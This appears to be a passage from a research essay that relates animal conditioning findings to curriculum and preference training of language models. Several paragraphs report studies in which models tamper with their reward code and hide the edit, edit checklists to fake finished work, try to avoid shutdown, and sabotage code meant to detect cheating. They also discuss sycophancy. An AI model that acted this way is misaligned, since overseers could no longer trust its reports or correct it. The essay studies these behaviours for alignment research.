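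The network in the simulation Krueger describes was an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory blocks that can hold information over many steps. Its shaping had seven stages. The first four trained it to remember the digits over longer and longer gaps, the next two trained it to remember A and B for one step, and the last was the full task. Networks that trained only on the full task needed an average of 186 epochs of about 150 symbols each. Shaped networks needed the equivalent of 74 epochs on the earlier stages and then 39 on the full task, which is about 39 percent fewer in total.

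But this gain depended on protecting what the network had already learned. For each new subtask, the researchers switched on a fresh memory block and switched off the earlier ones. For the full task, they made all the blocks active and trainable again. Without this protection, the last stage alone took 235 epochs, so shaping was worse than no shaping. Doubling the number of memory blocks barely helped, and doubling it again made things worse. Preference training normally has no such protection, since it updates the same parameters at every stage. But a pretrained language model differs greatly from a small network that starts with random weights, so the size of the problem may be very different.

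Shaping also changed how the networks generalized, even though all had reached the same accuracy on the task. They had trained with at most four letter pairs between digits. When the test sequences had up to 40, the error rate rose much less for the shaped networks than for the unshaped ones. In another test, Krueger left two letter pairs out of training, AZ and CX, neither of which is ever a target. The unshaped networks tended to mistake CX for a target, while the shaped ones tended to mistake AZ for one. The early stages had drilled the shaped networks on A and B, and these networks put too much weight on the first letter of a pair.

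Shaping can leave similar traces in animals. In experiments by Stokes and Balsam that Krueger reviews, two groups of rats learned to press a lever. The trainers first rewarded one group for rearing up and the other for nosing. The first group kept rearing as they pressed the lever. Differences caused by changes to the early or late stages of shaping remained even after the rats had practiced the final task at length. The final reward didn't depend on how a rat pressed the lever, so perhaps nothing removed the extra movement.

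Two training routes can lead to the same score but leave different habits, which is more interesting for learned values than the gain in speed. However, neither experiment tests order alone, because the groups also practiced different things.

### When a language model needs shaping

In on-policy training, a language model faces the same difficulty as Pliny. A common approach is to sample several answers to a prompt, score them, and make the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the score is simply pass or fail. If all the answers fail, none is better than the average, and the prompt teaches the model nothing. The same is true if all of them pass. With $n$ independent answers and a success rate of $p$, the probability that a group contains at least one pass and one failure is

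$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With 8 answers per group and a success rate of 0.001, only 0.8 percent of groups are useful. At a success rate of 0.2, 83 percent are, so the model gets something to learn from about a hundred times as often on these easier prompts. Staying on prompts that the model has mastered is just as wasteful as using ones that are too hard, because at a success rate of 0.999 the share of useful groups is back to 0.8 percent.

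Developers have other ways to deal with rare successes. They can sample more answers per prompt. At a success rate of 0.001, sampling 64 answers raises the share of prompts with at least one success to about 6 percent. They can also use graded scores from a reward model, which distinguish between two bad answers, so the better one can become more likely before any answer is good. This has much the same effect as a trainer rewarding the nearest approximation, without any change in the order of the prompts. Easier prompts help only if what the model learns from them raises its success rate on the hard ones, and several studies of reasoning curricula have found no benefit from the order itself.

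Many value-laden behaviors are common enough from the start to reinforce without shaping. A model that already refuses half of all harmful requests produces plenty of refusals to reward. Shaping is more likely to matter for behaviors the model almost never shows. If it admits a hidden mistake in a long task only once in a thousand attempts, ordinary sampling will rarely produce an admission to reward.

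The argument for shaping doesn't apply to fixed preference pairs, because someone has already written the better answer. Even if the model gives that answer a probability of one in a billion, DPO starts with the same weight on that pair as on any other. A curriculum may still change the result, but DPO can learn from the pairs without one.

Training can increase the margin between the chosen and rejected answers without making the model likely to write the chosen ones. Suppose the chosen answer has a probability of one in a million and training raises this to one in 100,000, while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.23, the same as in the earlier example with "blue" and "green", but the model will still write the chosen answer only about once in 100,000 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers raises their probability directly, which is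 one reason to do it first.

### Rewards for partial progress

Instead of moving the criterion, a designer can keep the final goal fixed and add small rewards along the way, which reinforcement learning researchers call reward shaping. The learner can then collect rewards before it can reach the goal, but the extra rewards may also teach it to do something other than reach the goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture on a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short track. Every step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, so a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back again therefore earns 1 point, and if later points count as much as earlier ones, the best plan is to repeat this forever. Randløv and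 Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. When an action $a$ takes the learner from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

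$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. On the bicycle track, γ is 1. If each position closer to the goal has a potential 3 points higher, a step forward brings 3 extra points and a step back takes them away again. Going forward and back now costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did without any extra rewards.

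The proof relies on a cancellation much like the one in the derivation of DPO. Adding $F$ lowers the long-run value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the actions keep their ranking and a policy that was best before is still best. A poor choice of potential can slow learning, but it can't make circling the best plan.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, and real training may stop before reaching it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that these extra rewards produce the same updates as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates, so in effect they give it a better first guess. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested them on a running humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally. Most successful robot training has used simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

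A language model could exploit partial rewards in the same way. If a judge gives a bonus for every reasoning step it rates as good, the model can get more reward by writing more steps. A potential-based version would reward a step only if it raised the estimated chance of a correct answer, and would penalize a step that lowered it. Skinner's dog couldn't collect rewards by circling, because approaching the cupboard was no longer rewarded once the criterion had moved to the handle.

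### Shaping unwanted behavior

Shaping doesn't depend on the trainer's intentions. Skinner describes a busy mother who ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only the loud ones. The child's voice gets louder on average. The mother gets used to the new level and again answers only the louder calls, so the volume rises again. She has raised the criterion, as the dog's trainer did with the line on the wall. The remedy is to respond to the quiet requests and never to the annoying ones. The mother's attention depends on the shouting, though a reward can also strengthen behavior that it didn't depend on.

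In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) deliberately set up a sequence of this kind, using reinforcement learning to train language models in a series of environments where dishonest behavior earned a high reward. In the early environments, a model could earn it by flattery, such as agreeing with the user's political views. In later ones, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. The researchers then tested the models in an environment not used in training, where a model could edit a copy of the code that calculated its own reward, which is known as reward tampering.

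Models trained on the whole curriculum tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent. In 7 of those trials they also changed the code's tests in a way that hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the models to stop flattering users made the later behaviors less common but did not eliminate them.

The rate of tampering was low, but the models had never been rewarded for it, so the tendency must have generalized from the milder behaviors. The experiment is weaker evidence about order, because it compared models with more and less of this training rather than models trained in the same environments in different orders. A shuffled curriculum might have had a similar effect.

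Later work showed that models can develop similar behavior without training on a graded series of tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid et al., 2024) let models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview try a task repeatedly, with their earlier attempts and the resulting rewards kept in the prompt. Some of the models discovered exploits, such as editing the task's checklist, even though their parameters never changed. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks. GPT-4.1 then preferred less knowledgeable graders, and in unrelated conversations it sometimes tried to avoid being shut down.

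In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used coding environments from Anthropic's actual training. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat in such environments, for example through documents added to its training data. The model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and other harmful behavior became more common at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12 percent of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other harmful behavior, although the model still cheated.

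The information about cheating made the first successful exploit likely enough for reinforcement to act on, which easier stages would otherwise have had to do. So even if a developer removes every easy exploit from early training, a model may still learn a serious one later if it already knows how the exploit works and sometimes tries it.

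## Behavior rewarded by accident and cues learned first

A reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it, including behavior that did nothing to earn it. Preference training has the same weakness because a label marks a whole answer as better, which rewards the answer's length, tone and agreement with the user along with its honesty. Animal research suggests that a learner may repeat behavior that only coincided with a reward, or may fail to learn about one feature because it already relies on another.

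### Skinner's pigeons

For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A hopper offered food for five seconds every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a response so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

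Skinner thought the cause of such behavior was usually obvious. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does that more often and is more likely to be doing it when food next arrives. Feeding once a minute established behavior much less well than feeding every 15 seconds, because the behavior went unrewarded too many times in between. Once established, a response could last a long time. One bird that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 further responses after the food stopped before it nearly quit. Resuming the timed feeding revived the hop. After a second extinction, however, the bird began walking around the cage instead, as one would expect if chance selects the response.

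Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with food every 12 seconds, or at irregular intervals, and recorded sixteen kinds of behavior second by second. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval, all four birds that received free food ended up pecking at the wall that held the food opening. Three of them had at first spent most of their time with their heads in the opening. This behavior coincided with food more often than any other, so on Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but pecking, which is how pigeons eat, abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session.

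The birds pecked more when food was more likely. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, and two of the birds pecked slightly less during that stretch.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, reused Skinner's 15-second feeding interval and found that their birds behaved almost identically. After eating, a bird often circled away from the hopper, then stepped, bobbed and bumped along the hopper wall until the next feeding. In another experiment, they trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles before starting the timed feedings, so that these responses would often coincide with food. Both responses soon gave way to the usual behavior along the wall. That behavior also returned after 12 sessions without food. Even when the researchers withheld food from birds that stayed near the hopper, all four birds in that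 experiment developed the wall behavior at first, and one kept it up.

Chance therefore plays some part, though a smaller one than Skinner thought. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, cite experiments in which three earned rewards were enough to keep an animal responding after the rewards stopped depending on the response, although response rates usually fall after such a change. They also describe an experiment by Killeen in which pigeons chose one key if their own peck had turned off a light and another if the light had gone off by itself. The pigeons were right 80 to 90 percent of the time, so they can distinguish cause from coincidence fairly well. Accidental rewards seem able to maintain or adjust a behavior that is already frequent, but most of the behavior comes from what pigeons ordinarily do around food. This resembles instinctive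 drift, in which a species' innate behavior displaces a trained one.

### Lucky answers and random rewards

A model that trains on fixed pairs can't get into the loop that Skinner described, because the pairs stay the same whatever the model does. If judges don't care about a feature, it will appear more in the chosen answer in some pairs and more in the rejected answer in others. These differences nearly cancel out over a large dataset, but may not in a small one. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair contains a joke, and the judges ignore jokes. With 25 pairs, there is a 21 percent chance that the chosen answer has the joke at least 15 times. With 2,500 pairs, an imbalance of the same proportion is practically impossible. Accidental lessons are therefore most likely on topics with few pairs, or in a short first stage of a curriculum.

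The loop is possible in on-policy training. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that wrong reasoning can lead to the right option by luck, and the reward then reinforces that reasoning. Lucky guesses become rarer when there are more options. *RAGEN* (2025) describes a model playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model's stated plans were incoherent, and one was to push the target, but its moves still solved the puzzle and earned the reward.

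Researchers have also given rewards at random, regardless of the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of open models, improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

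The review lists three competing explanations:

- Clipping, a limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability, may favor answers that were already likely. Qwen's habit of reasoning in code, which helps on these problems, would then grow stronger.
- The model may have memorized the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500, against 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
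- The effect may depend on how strong the model is. Some researchers calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and they found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the second explanation and traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also mentions experiments in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

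*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train models saved at different points in training. Early versions barely improved, while some from the middle of training reached high accuracy. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to strengthen. But the mix of answers can't be the whole explanation, because when two versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, the more accurate one still gained more on average.

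In both the pigeons and the models, a reward that carried no information brought out behavior that the learner already had. A model may therefore show more of some good behavior after on-policy training even if the labels didn't teach it. A control run with random labels would help to detect this. The effect should be weaker in DPO on fixed pairs, because random labels push toward a behavior as often as away from it.

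### Features that chosen answers share

Length and agreement are a bigger problem than jokes because chosen answers may consistently be longer and agree more with the user. If judges prefer long answers, the reward does depend on length, so learning to write at length isn't "superstitious." But the model can also learn this if good answers merely tend to be longer, because the data don't show whether judges chose them for their quality or their length.

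The evidence on length is mixed. According to earlier studies cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among chosen ones, and reinforcement learning from human preferences greatly amplifies even a slight imbalance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset for training reward models, and found several surface features more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. But in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzed, chosen answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940, and slightly more positive in tone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that DPO shows similar length-based shortcuts when trained for longer.

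Training can turn a slight preference into a large one. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, judges pick the one that agrees with the user 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The exact solution from the DPO derivation multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by $e^{0.20/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when β is 0.1, so a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 88 percent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general condition for this growth, in which a single statistic of the judges' choices between agreeing and disagreeing answers determines whether the learned reward favors agreement.

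Whether real judges have such a preference depends on the situation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public preference datasets and found that chosen answers were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This is less alarming than a general taste for flattery, but when the user is right, the accurate answer is also the agreeable one, so the model can't learn from the label which quality matters.

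Written principles don't necessarily remove a bias toward sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the open model Gemma chose between answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to these choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Penalizing sycophancy directly made the trained models less sensitive to the user's opinion, including on kinds of text left out of training. But *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can shift the pressure to another, for example from length to sycophancy or displays of confidence.

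### Blocking

When two cues predict the same outcome, an animal that already relies on one may learn little about the other. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, demonstrated this effect, called blocking, with rats that pressed a bar for food. A noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin measured learning by dividing the presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing during the signal.

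Rats that had only eight trials with noise and light together almost stopped pressing when the light later came on alone, with a ratio of 0.05. Other rats first had 16 trials with the noise alone and then the same eight combined trials. Their ratio was 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 of rats that had never experienced the light with a shock.

The groups compared so far differed in both the amount and the order of their training. But Kamin also gave one group the same 24 trials in reverse order, with the combined trials first. These rats had a ratio of 0.25, so they had learned significantly more about the light than the rats given the combined trials last. Kamin attributed their ratio being higher than 0.05 to the four days since they last saw the light.

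Kamin concluded that a shock causes learning only if it surprises the animal. After 16 trials the noise already predicts the shock, so the light adds no information. When Kamin made the shock four times as strong as soon as he introduced the light, the rats did learn about the light, and the ratio fell to 0.14.

Rescorla and Wagner turned this idea into a formula, which *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains. Each cue has a strength $V$, and after every trial the strength of each cue that was present changes by

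$$\Delta V = \eta\,\big(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V\big)$$

Here λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, the sum covers all the cues on that trial, and η sets the speed of learning. The part in parentheses is the prediction error, which all the cues share. With λ at 1 and η at 0.3, the strength of the noise rises from 0 to 0.30 after one trial, 0.51 after two, 0.66 after three, and 0.997 after 16. When the light appears, the error is only 0.003, so the light gains almost no strength. The table gives the final strengths for four schedules.

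| Schedule | Noise | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 8 combined trials only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 noise trials, then 8 combined | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 combined trials, then 16 noise | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One combined trial and two noise trials, repeated 8 times | 0.97 | 0.09 |

The last row matters because researchers usually compare curricula with shuffled training. When the trials alternate, the noise gains so much strength that noise and light together predict more than 1. The error on the combined trials then becomes negative, so the light loses the strength it had gained. According to the formula, noise-first training differs greatly from noise-last training but only slightly from a mixture.

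### How reliable blocking is

Maes, Boddez and colleagues, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), tried to produce blocking in 15 experiments with mice and rats and never found a significant effect. Their combined data were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was. They also criticized older control groups, such as Kamin's, whose rats had received no earlier shocks. The other rats may have learned less about the light because they were used to being shocked. But Kamin had found that earlier training with the noise didn't slow learning when the light later appeared alone, which counts against this explanation.

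Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that ten of the 15 experiments combined two cues of the same kind, such as two sounds. Animals tend to treat similar cues as a whole, and newer theories predict weak blocking in that case. In three other experiments, even the control animals responded so little to the second cue that blocking would have been hard to detect. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) raised further objections to the methods. Maes and colleagues answered Soto in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, maintaining that the conditions for blocking are poorly understood.

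Blocking is probably real, but not every learner has to show it. The similarity of cues also affects the comparison with text, because length and thoroughness are harder to tell apart than a noise and a light, and a language model may not represent them separately.

### Shortcuts that networks learn first

The Rescorla–Wagner formula is the same as a gradient step on the squared prediction error of a linear model, so blocking can occur in gradient training. DPO differs in that gradient saturation can make a pair's weight very small but never negative. The model should therefore learn a feature that comes second slowly, rather than not at all. IPO should be closer to the Rescorla–Wagner formula because it has a finite target margin.

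One cue may block another even when training on both starts at the same time. Kamin trained rats on a bright light and a faint noise together from the beginning. They learned about the light (ratio 0.03) but hardly about the noise (0.42). With a stronger shock, rats learned each signal quickly and no longer ignored the noise. Kamin suggested that the cue an animal learns faster blocks the slower one within the same set of trials.

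Neural networks do something similar with shortcuts, which are simple features that usually go with the right answer. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network that had to learn whether two inputs differed. A third input simply matched the correct label in most examples. They proved that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast, and that this suppresses learning of the real rule. If counterexamples are rare enough, the network ends up following the shortcut and is almost always wrong when it fails, even with enough examples to have learned the real rule without the shortcut. With a constant share of counterexamples, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule as well but keeps the shortcut.

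*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for early training when the shortcut is frequent and strong enough. In both cases the examples came in no special order, so shuffling preference pairs does not protect against learning a surface feature first.

A reward model that relies on surface cues can do worse than chance when those cues are misleading. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B on a public preference dataset. It correctly ranked 91.3 percent of the easy pairs in RM-Bench but only 41.3 percent of the hard pairs, where surface cues are misleading and guessing would get 50 percent right. They then edited surface features of the chosen answers, such as formatting or wordiness, and measured how much the reward margin changed. Giving less weight to pairs with large changes raised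 accuracy on the hard pairs to 50.0 percent and left accuracy on the easy pairs almost unchanged.

This worked only because Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement during training. When they measured only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5 percent, lower than with ordinary training. The model had not yet developed the shortcuts, so the measurement could not find the pairs that would later encourage them. Difficulty scores calculated in advance may have the same limitation.

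### Two predictions about easy-first training

If a surface feature is enough to identify the chosen answer in easy pairs, an easy-first curriculum should teach the model that feature. Hard pairs in which the same feature favors the chosen answer would then produce little gradient, so the model would learn little about the value from them. This could easily happen when the difficulty score is the gap between two answers' ratings, because the gap tends to be largest when one answer is better in every way, including style.

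The opposite prediction is that easy pairs teach the model the value itself. Suppose these pairs contrast plain honesty with plain deception, and the answers otherwise match in length and tone. The model can rank them only by honesty, and learning to do so should block it from later learning to rely on surface features. Lawrence similarly explained easy-to-hard learning in animals by proposing that an easy problem teaches which feature matters. Standard datasets may not contain enough such pairs, since the two answers often differ little in the values they express.

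The same calculation produces both outcomes. As in the earlier example with politeness and truthfulness, a model has one weight for a surface feature and one for a value, both starting at 0. It takes ten gradient steps of size 1 on an easy pair. In one run, the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one on the surface feature and 1 higher on the value. In the other run, it scores 2 higher on the value and the same on the surface feature. The table shows how strongly three hard pairs would then push the model, compared with 0.50 for each at the start of training.

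| Hard pair: the chosen answer is better on the value by 1 and | Weight after an easy pair with a surface difference | Weight after an easy pair with only a value difference |
|---|---|---|
| ahead by 1 on the surface feature | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| equal on the surface feature | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| behind by 1 on the surface feature | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The first run goes badly only if the surface feature keeps favoring the chosen answers. The model ranks the pair in the last row wrongly, but it also learns the most from that pair. In the second run, the model already ranks all three pairs correctly, so a low weight does no harm. In the first row, a low weight even helps, because it limits what the model learns about the surface feature. The result depends on both the position of the easy pairs and what they have in common.

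To decide between the predictions, researchers need test pairs in which the surface feature and the value favor different answers, such as a short, honest answer and a long, flattering one. A model could rank ordinary pairs correctly by either the surface feature or the value. Researchers could train models on the same preference pairs in easy-first, hard-first and shuffled order, then compare their choices on the test pairs. If the easy-first models reliably chose the long, flattering answers more often than the shuffled ones did, this would support the first prediction, while choosing them less often would support the second. Repeating the experiment with easy pairs matched for length and tone would show whether the surface feature was responsible.

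The models should also write their own answers. *From Constitutions to Control* uses a suitable task, in which a model evaluates the same text after the user claims to like it or to dislike it. If the evaluation changes with the user's opinion, the model has learned to agree.

A further experiment could vary when pairs that contradict the surface feature appear in training. Kamin found that extinguishing the rats' response to the noise before the combined trials prevented blocking, but extinguishing it afterward did not make up for their failure to learn about the light. Later correction may work better in preference training, because a pair in which the better answer is also the shorter and less flattering one weakens the model's reliance on the surface feature and teaches the value in the same step.

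## Instinctive drift, extinction and the return of earlier behavior

Trained behavior in animals does not always last. In instinctive drift, it deteriorates even though the animal could still earn the reward. In extinction, it fades when the reward stops and can come back later. Language models lose trained behavior too. Drift could happen under any order of preference data, while extinction depends on what a later stage leaves out.

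### The Brelands' raccoon, pigs and chickens

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, fairs and television, and by 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases in which the training broke down.

The Brelands tried to train one raccoon to put coins into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin for food. When they added the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside and pulled it out again before letting go. They then required two coins per reward, and the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned no food, yet it got worse with time, and the Brelands had to give up the exhibit.

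The pigs carried large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" several feet away, usually four or five for each reward. At first a pig ran quickly. Over weeks or months it slowed down, because it kept dropping the coin, pushing it with its snout and tossing it in the air. In the end a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. This happened in pig after pig, and making them hungrier made it worse.

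In another exhibit, chickens had to peck toy capsules off a slide. They did this well while the trainers placed the capsules by hand. Once the capsules rolled toward the chickens, at least a fifth of the birds began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor, which earned no food.

Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root for food, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. The Brelands concluded that an animal with a strong instinctive behavior close to the trained one will drift toward the instinctive one, even if this delays or prevents the reward. They called this instinctive drift. They blamed the failures on three assumptions of the conditioning theory they had learned: that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that a trainer can attach any response to any stimulus about equally well.

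The paper is a short report from practitioners, without control groups or systematic counts. In two cases, the trouble began when the trainers changed the task, by adding the box or letting the capsules roll. The pigs are the clearest example because they got worse for weeks while the task and the reward stayed the same.

### Pecking that costs food

Staddon and Simmelhag thought that drift resembled Pavlovian conditioning more than learning from reward. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal that regularly comes before food starts to produce food-related behavior, whether or not that behavior is rewarded. On this view, a pig roots at the coin because coins have often come before food.

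In 1969, Williams and Williams tested whether such behavior could persist when it made the animal lose food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes the experiment and the discovery that led to it. Brown and Jenkins had lit up a disk, called a key, just before feeding pigeons. Pecking the key had no effect on the food, but 68 of 70 birds pecked it within 160 trials. Williams and Williams lit the key for six seconds and then gave food only if the pigeon had not pecked. All ten birds that had this rule from the start began to peck, and all but one kept doing it. Other birds, which had first earned food by pecking, pecked slightly less under the new rule but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

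Accidental reward can't easily explain this, since a peck always cancelled the food on that trial. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, gave the same pigeons a red key on which pecking cancelled the food and a white key on which pecking had no effect on the food. The cancellation rule affected the birds' pecking but didn't stop it.

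The size of the effect is uncertain. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, with a slightly different procedure, found less of the pecking that loses the birds food. They reproduced both results with simulated birds that had two learning systems. One learned the consequences of each action, so it could learn not to peck. The other attached value to objects that predicted food and drew the birds toward those objects. The simulated birds pecked persistently when the second system had more influence. Lesaint and colleagues set the parameters by hand to fit the data, so the simulation is only a possible explanation.

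If this explanation is right, drift needs a second learning process that keeps working against the reward. Ordinary DPO has no obvious equivalent, because all of its updates come from the preference labels, and a label doesn't produce a behavior the way food produces pecking.

### Behavior that returns after extinction

In extinction the reward really does stop. The Rescorla–Wagner formula treats this as unlearning: if the noise no longer comes with a shock, its strength falls back toward zero and nothing remains. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this is wrong, because an extinguished response can return in several ways:

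- In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after some time has passed.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives the original reward or shock for free.
- In renewal, it returns when the surroundings change.
- In resurgence, which Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, studied together with spontaneous recovery, it returns when a newer behavior stops earning as much as before.

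Animals also often relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it.

Renewal shows most directly that the earlier learning survives. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that learned to press a lever in one box, then stopped in a second box that looked, smelled and felt different, where pressing earned nothing. The rats pressed again when they were back in the first box. Responses can also return in a third place that the animal associates with neither training nor extinction. Bouton concludes that what an animal learns second depends more on context than what it learned first does. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* reports that renewal occurs in humans, rodents and pigeons.

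If a place counts as a cue, the Rescorla–Wagner formula, and therefore gradient training, can produce renewal without a separate memory for extinction. Suppose a tone comes with food in place A until the prediction reaches 1, with the tone and the place each at a strength of 0.5. The tone then comes without food in place B, where the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0 as the tone drops to 0.25 and place B drops from 0 to −0.25. The animal now expects no food in place B, but its prediction is still 0.75 in place A and 0.25 in a new place. The tone keeps some of its strength because half of the change went to place B.

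For a language model, the context is the kind of prompt. Post-training comes after pretraining and mostly uses ordinary chat, so its effects could be weaker in unusual contexts. This would fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that a prefill attack often succeeded on a model that was safe on most plain requests. Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart, since a stored model doesn't change over time.

### Intermittent reinforcement and the end of a curriculum

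A behavior that was rewarded only some of the time lasts longer after the rewards stop than one that was rewarded every time. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* gives the usual advice for animal trainers, which is to reward every correct response at first, so the animal learns it quickly, and then switch to intermittent rewards, so the response lasts longer if the rewards stop.

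*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation, that the animal responds until it has missed enough expected rewards. A pigeon that has always earned food can notice the change after one or two failures. If each response has only a 10 percent chance of earning food, ten failures in a row will still happen 35 percent of the time, and it takes 44 for the chance to drop below 1 percent. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* also notes that partial reinforcement makes extinction harder to distinguish from training. *Avian Emotions* adds that animals on a partial reinforcement schedule learn to respond just after an unrewarded trial, so a series of unrewarded trials disturbs them less.

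This mechanism doesn't carry over well to preference training, so it gives little reason to end a preference curriculum with sparse or inconsistent rewards. In on-policy training that compares several answers to a prompt, withholding the reward from all of them has no effect by itself. If the training also includes a KL penalty, the model will move back toward its reference, because the exact solution from the DPO derivation is the reference model when the reward is zero. That pull doesn't depend on whether earlier rewards came every time or only sometimes.

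In DPO, inconsistent labels should make a behavior less persistent. If judges choose the honest answer three times out of four, the reward margin that minimizes the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. If they always choose it, the margin can keep growing. In a model with a single weight and a step size of 1, reversing the labels turns a margin of 1.10 negative in two steps and a margin of 3 negative in four. An animal that was rewarded only some of the time persists because it can't yet tell that the rewards have stopped, whereas a gradient step follows the current label.

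One part of the animal explanation may still be useful. If a behavior lasts longer when the end of training resembles what comes afterward, a curriculum should end with examples similar to the situations the model will encounter later, rather than a narrow set of very similar hard pairs. This is a hypothesis about preference training, but related experiments with supervised fine-tuning support it.

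### Elasticity

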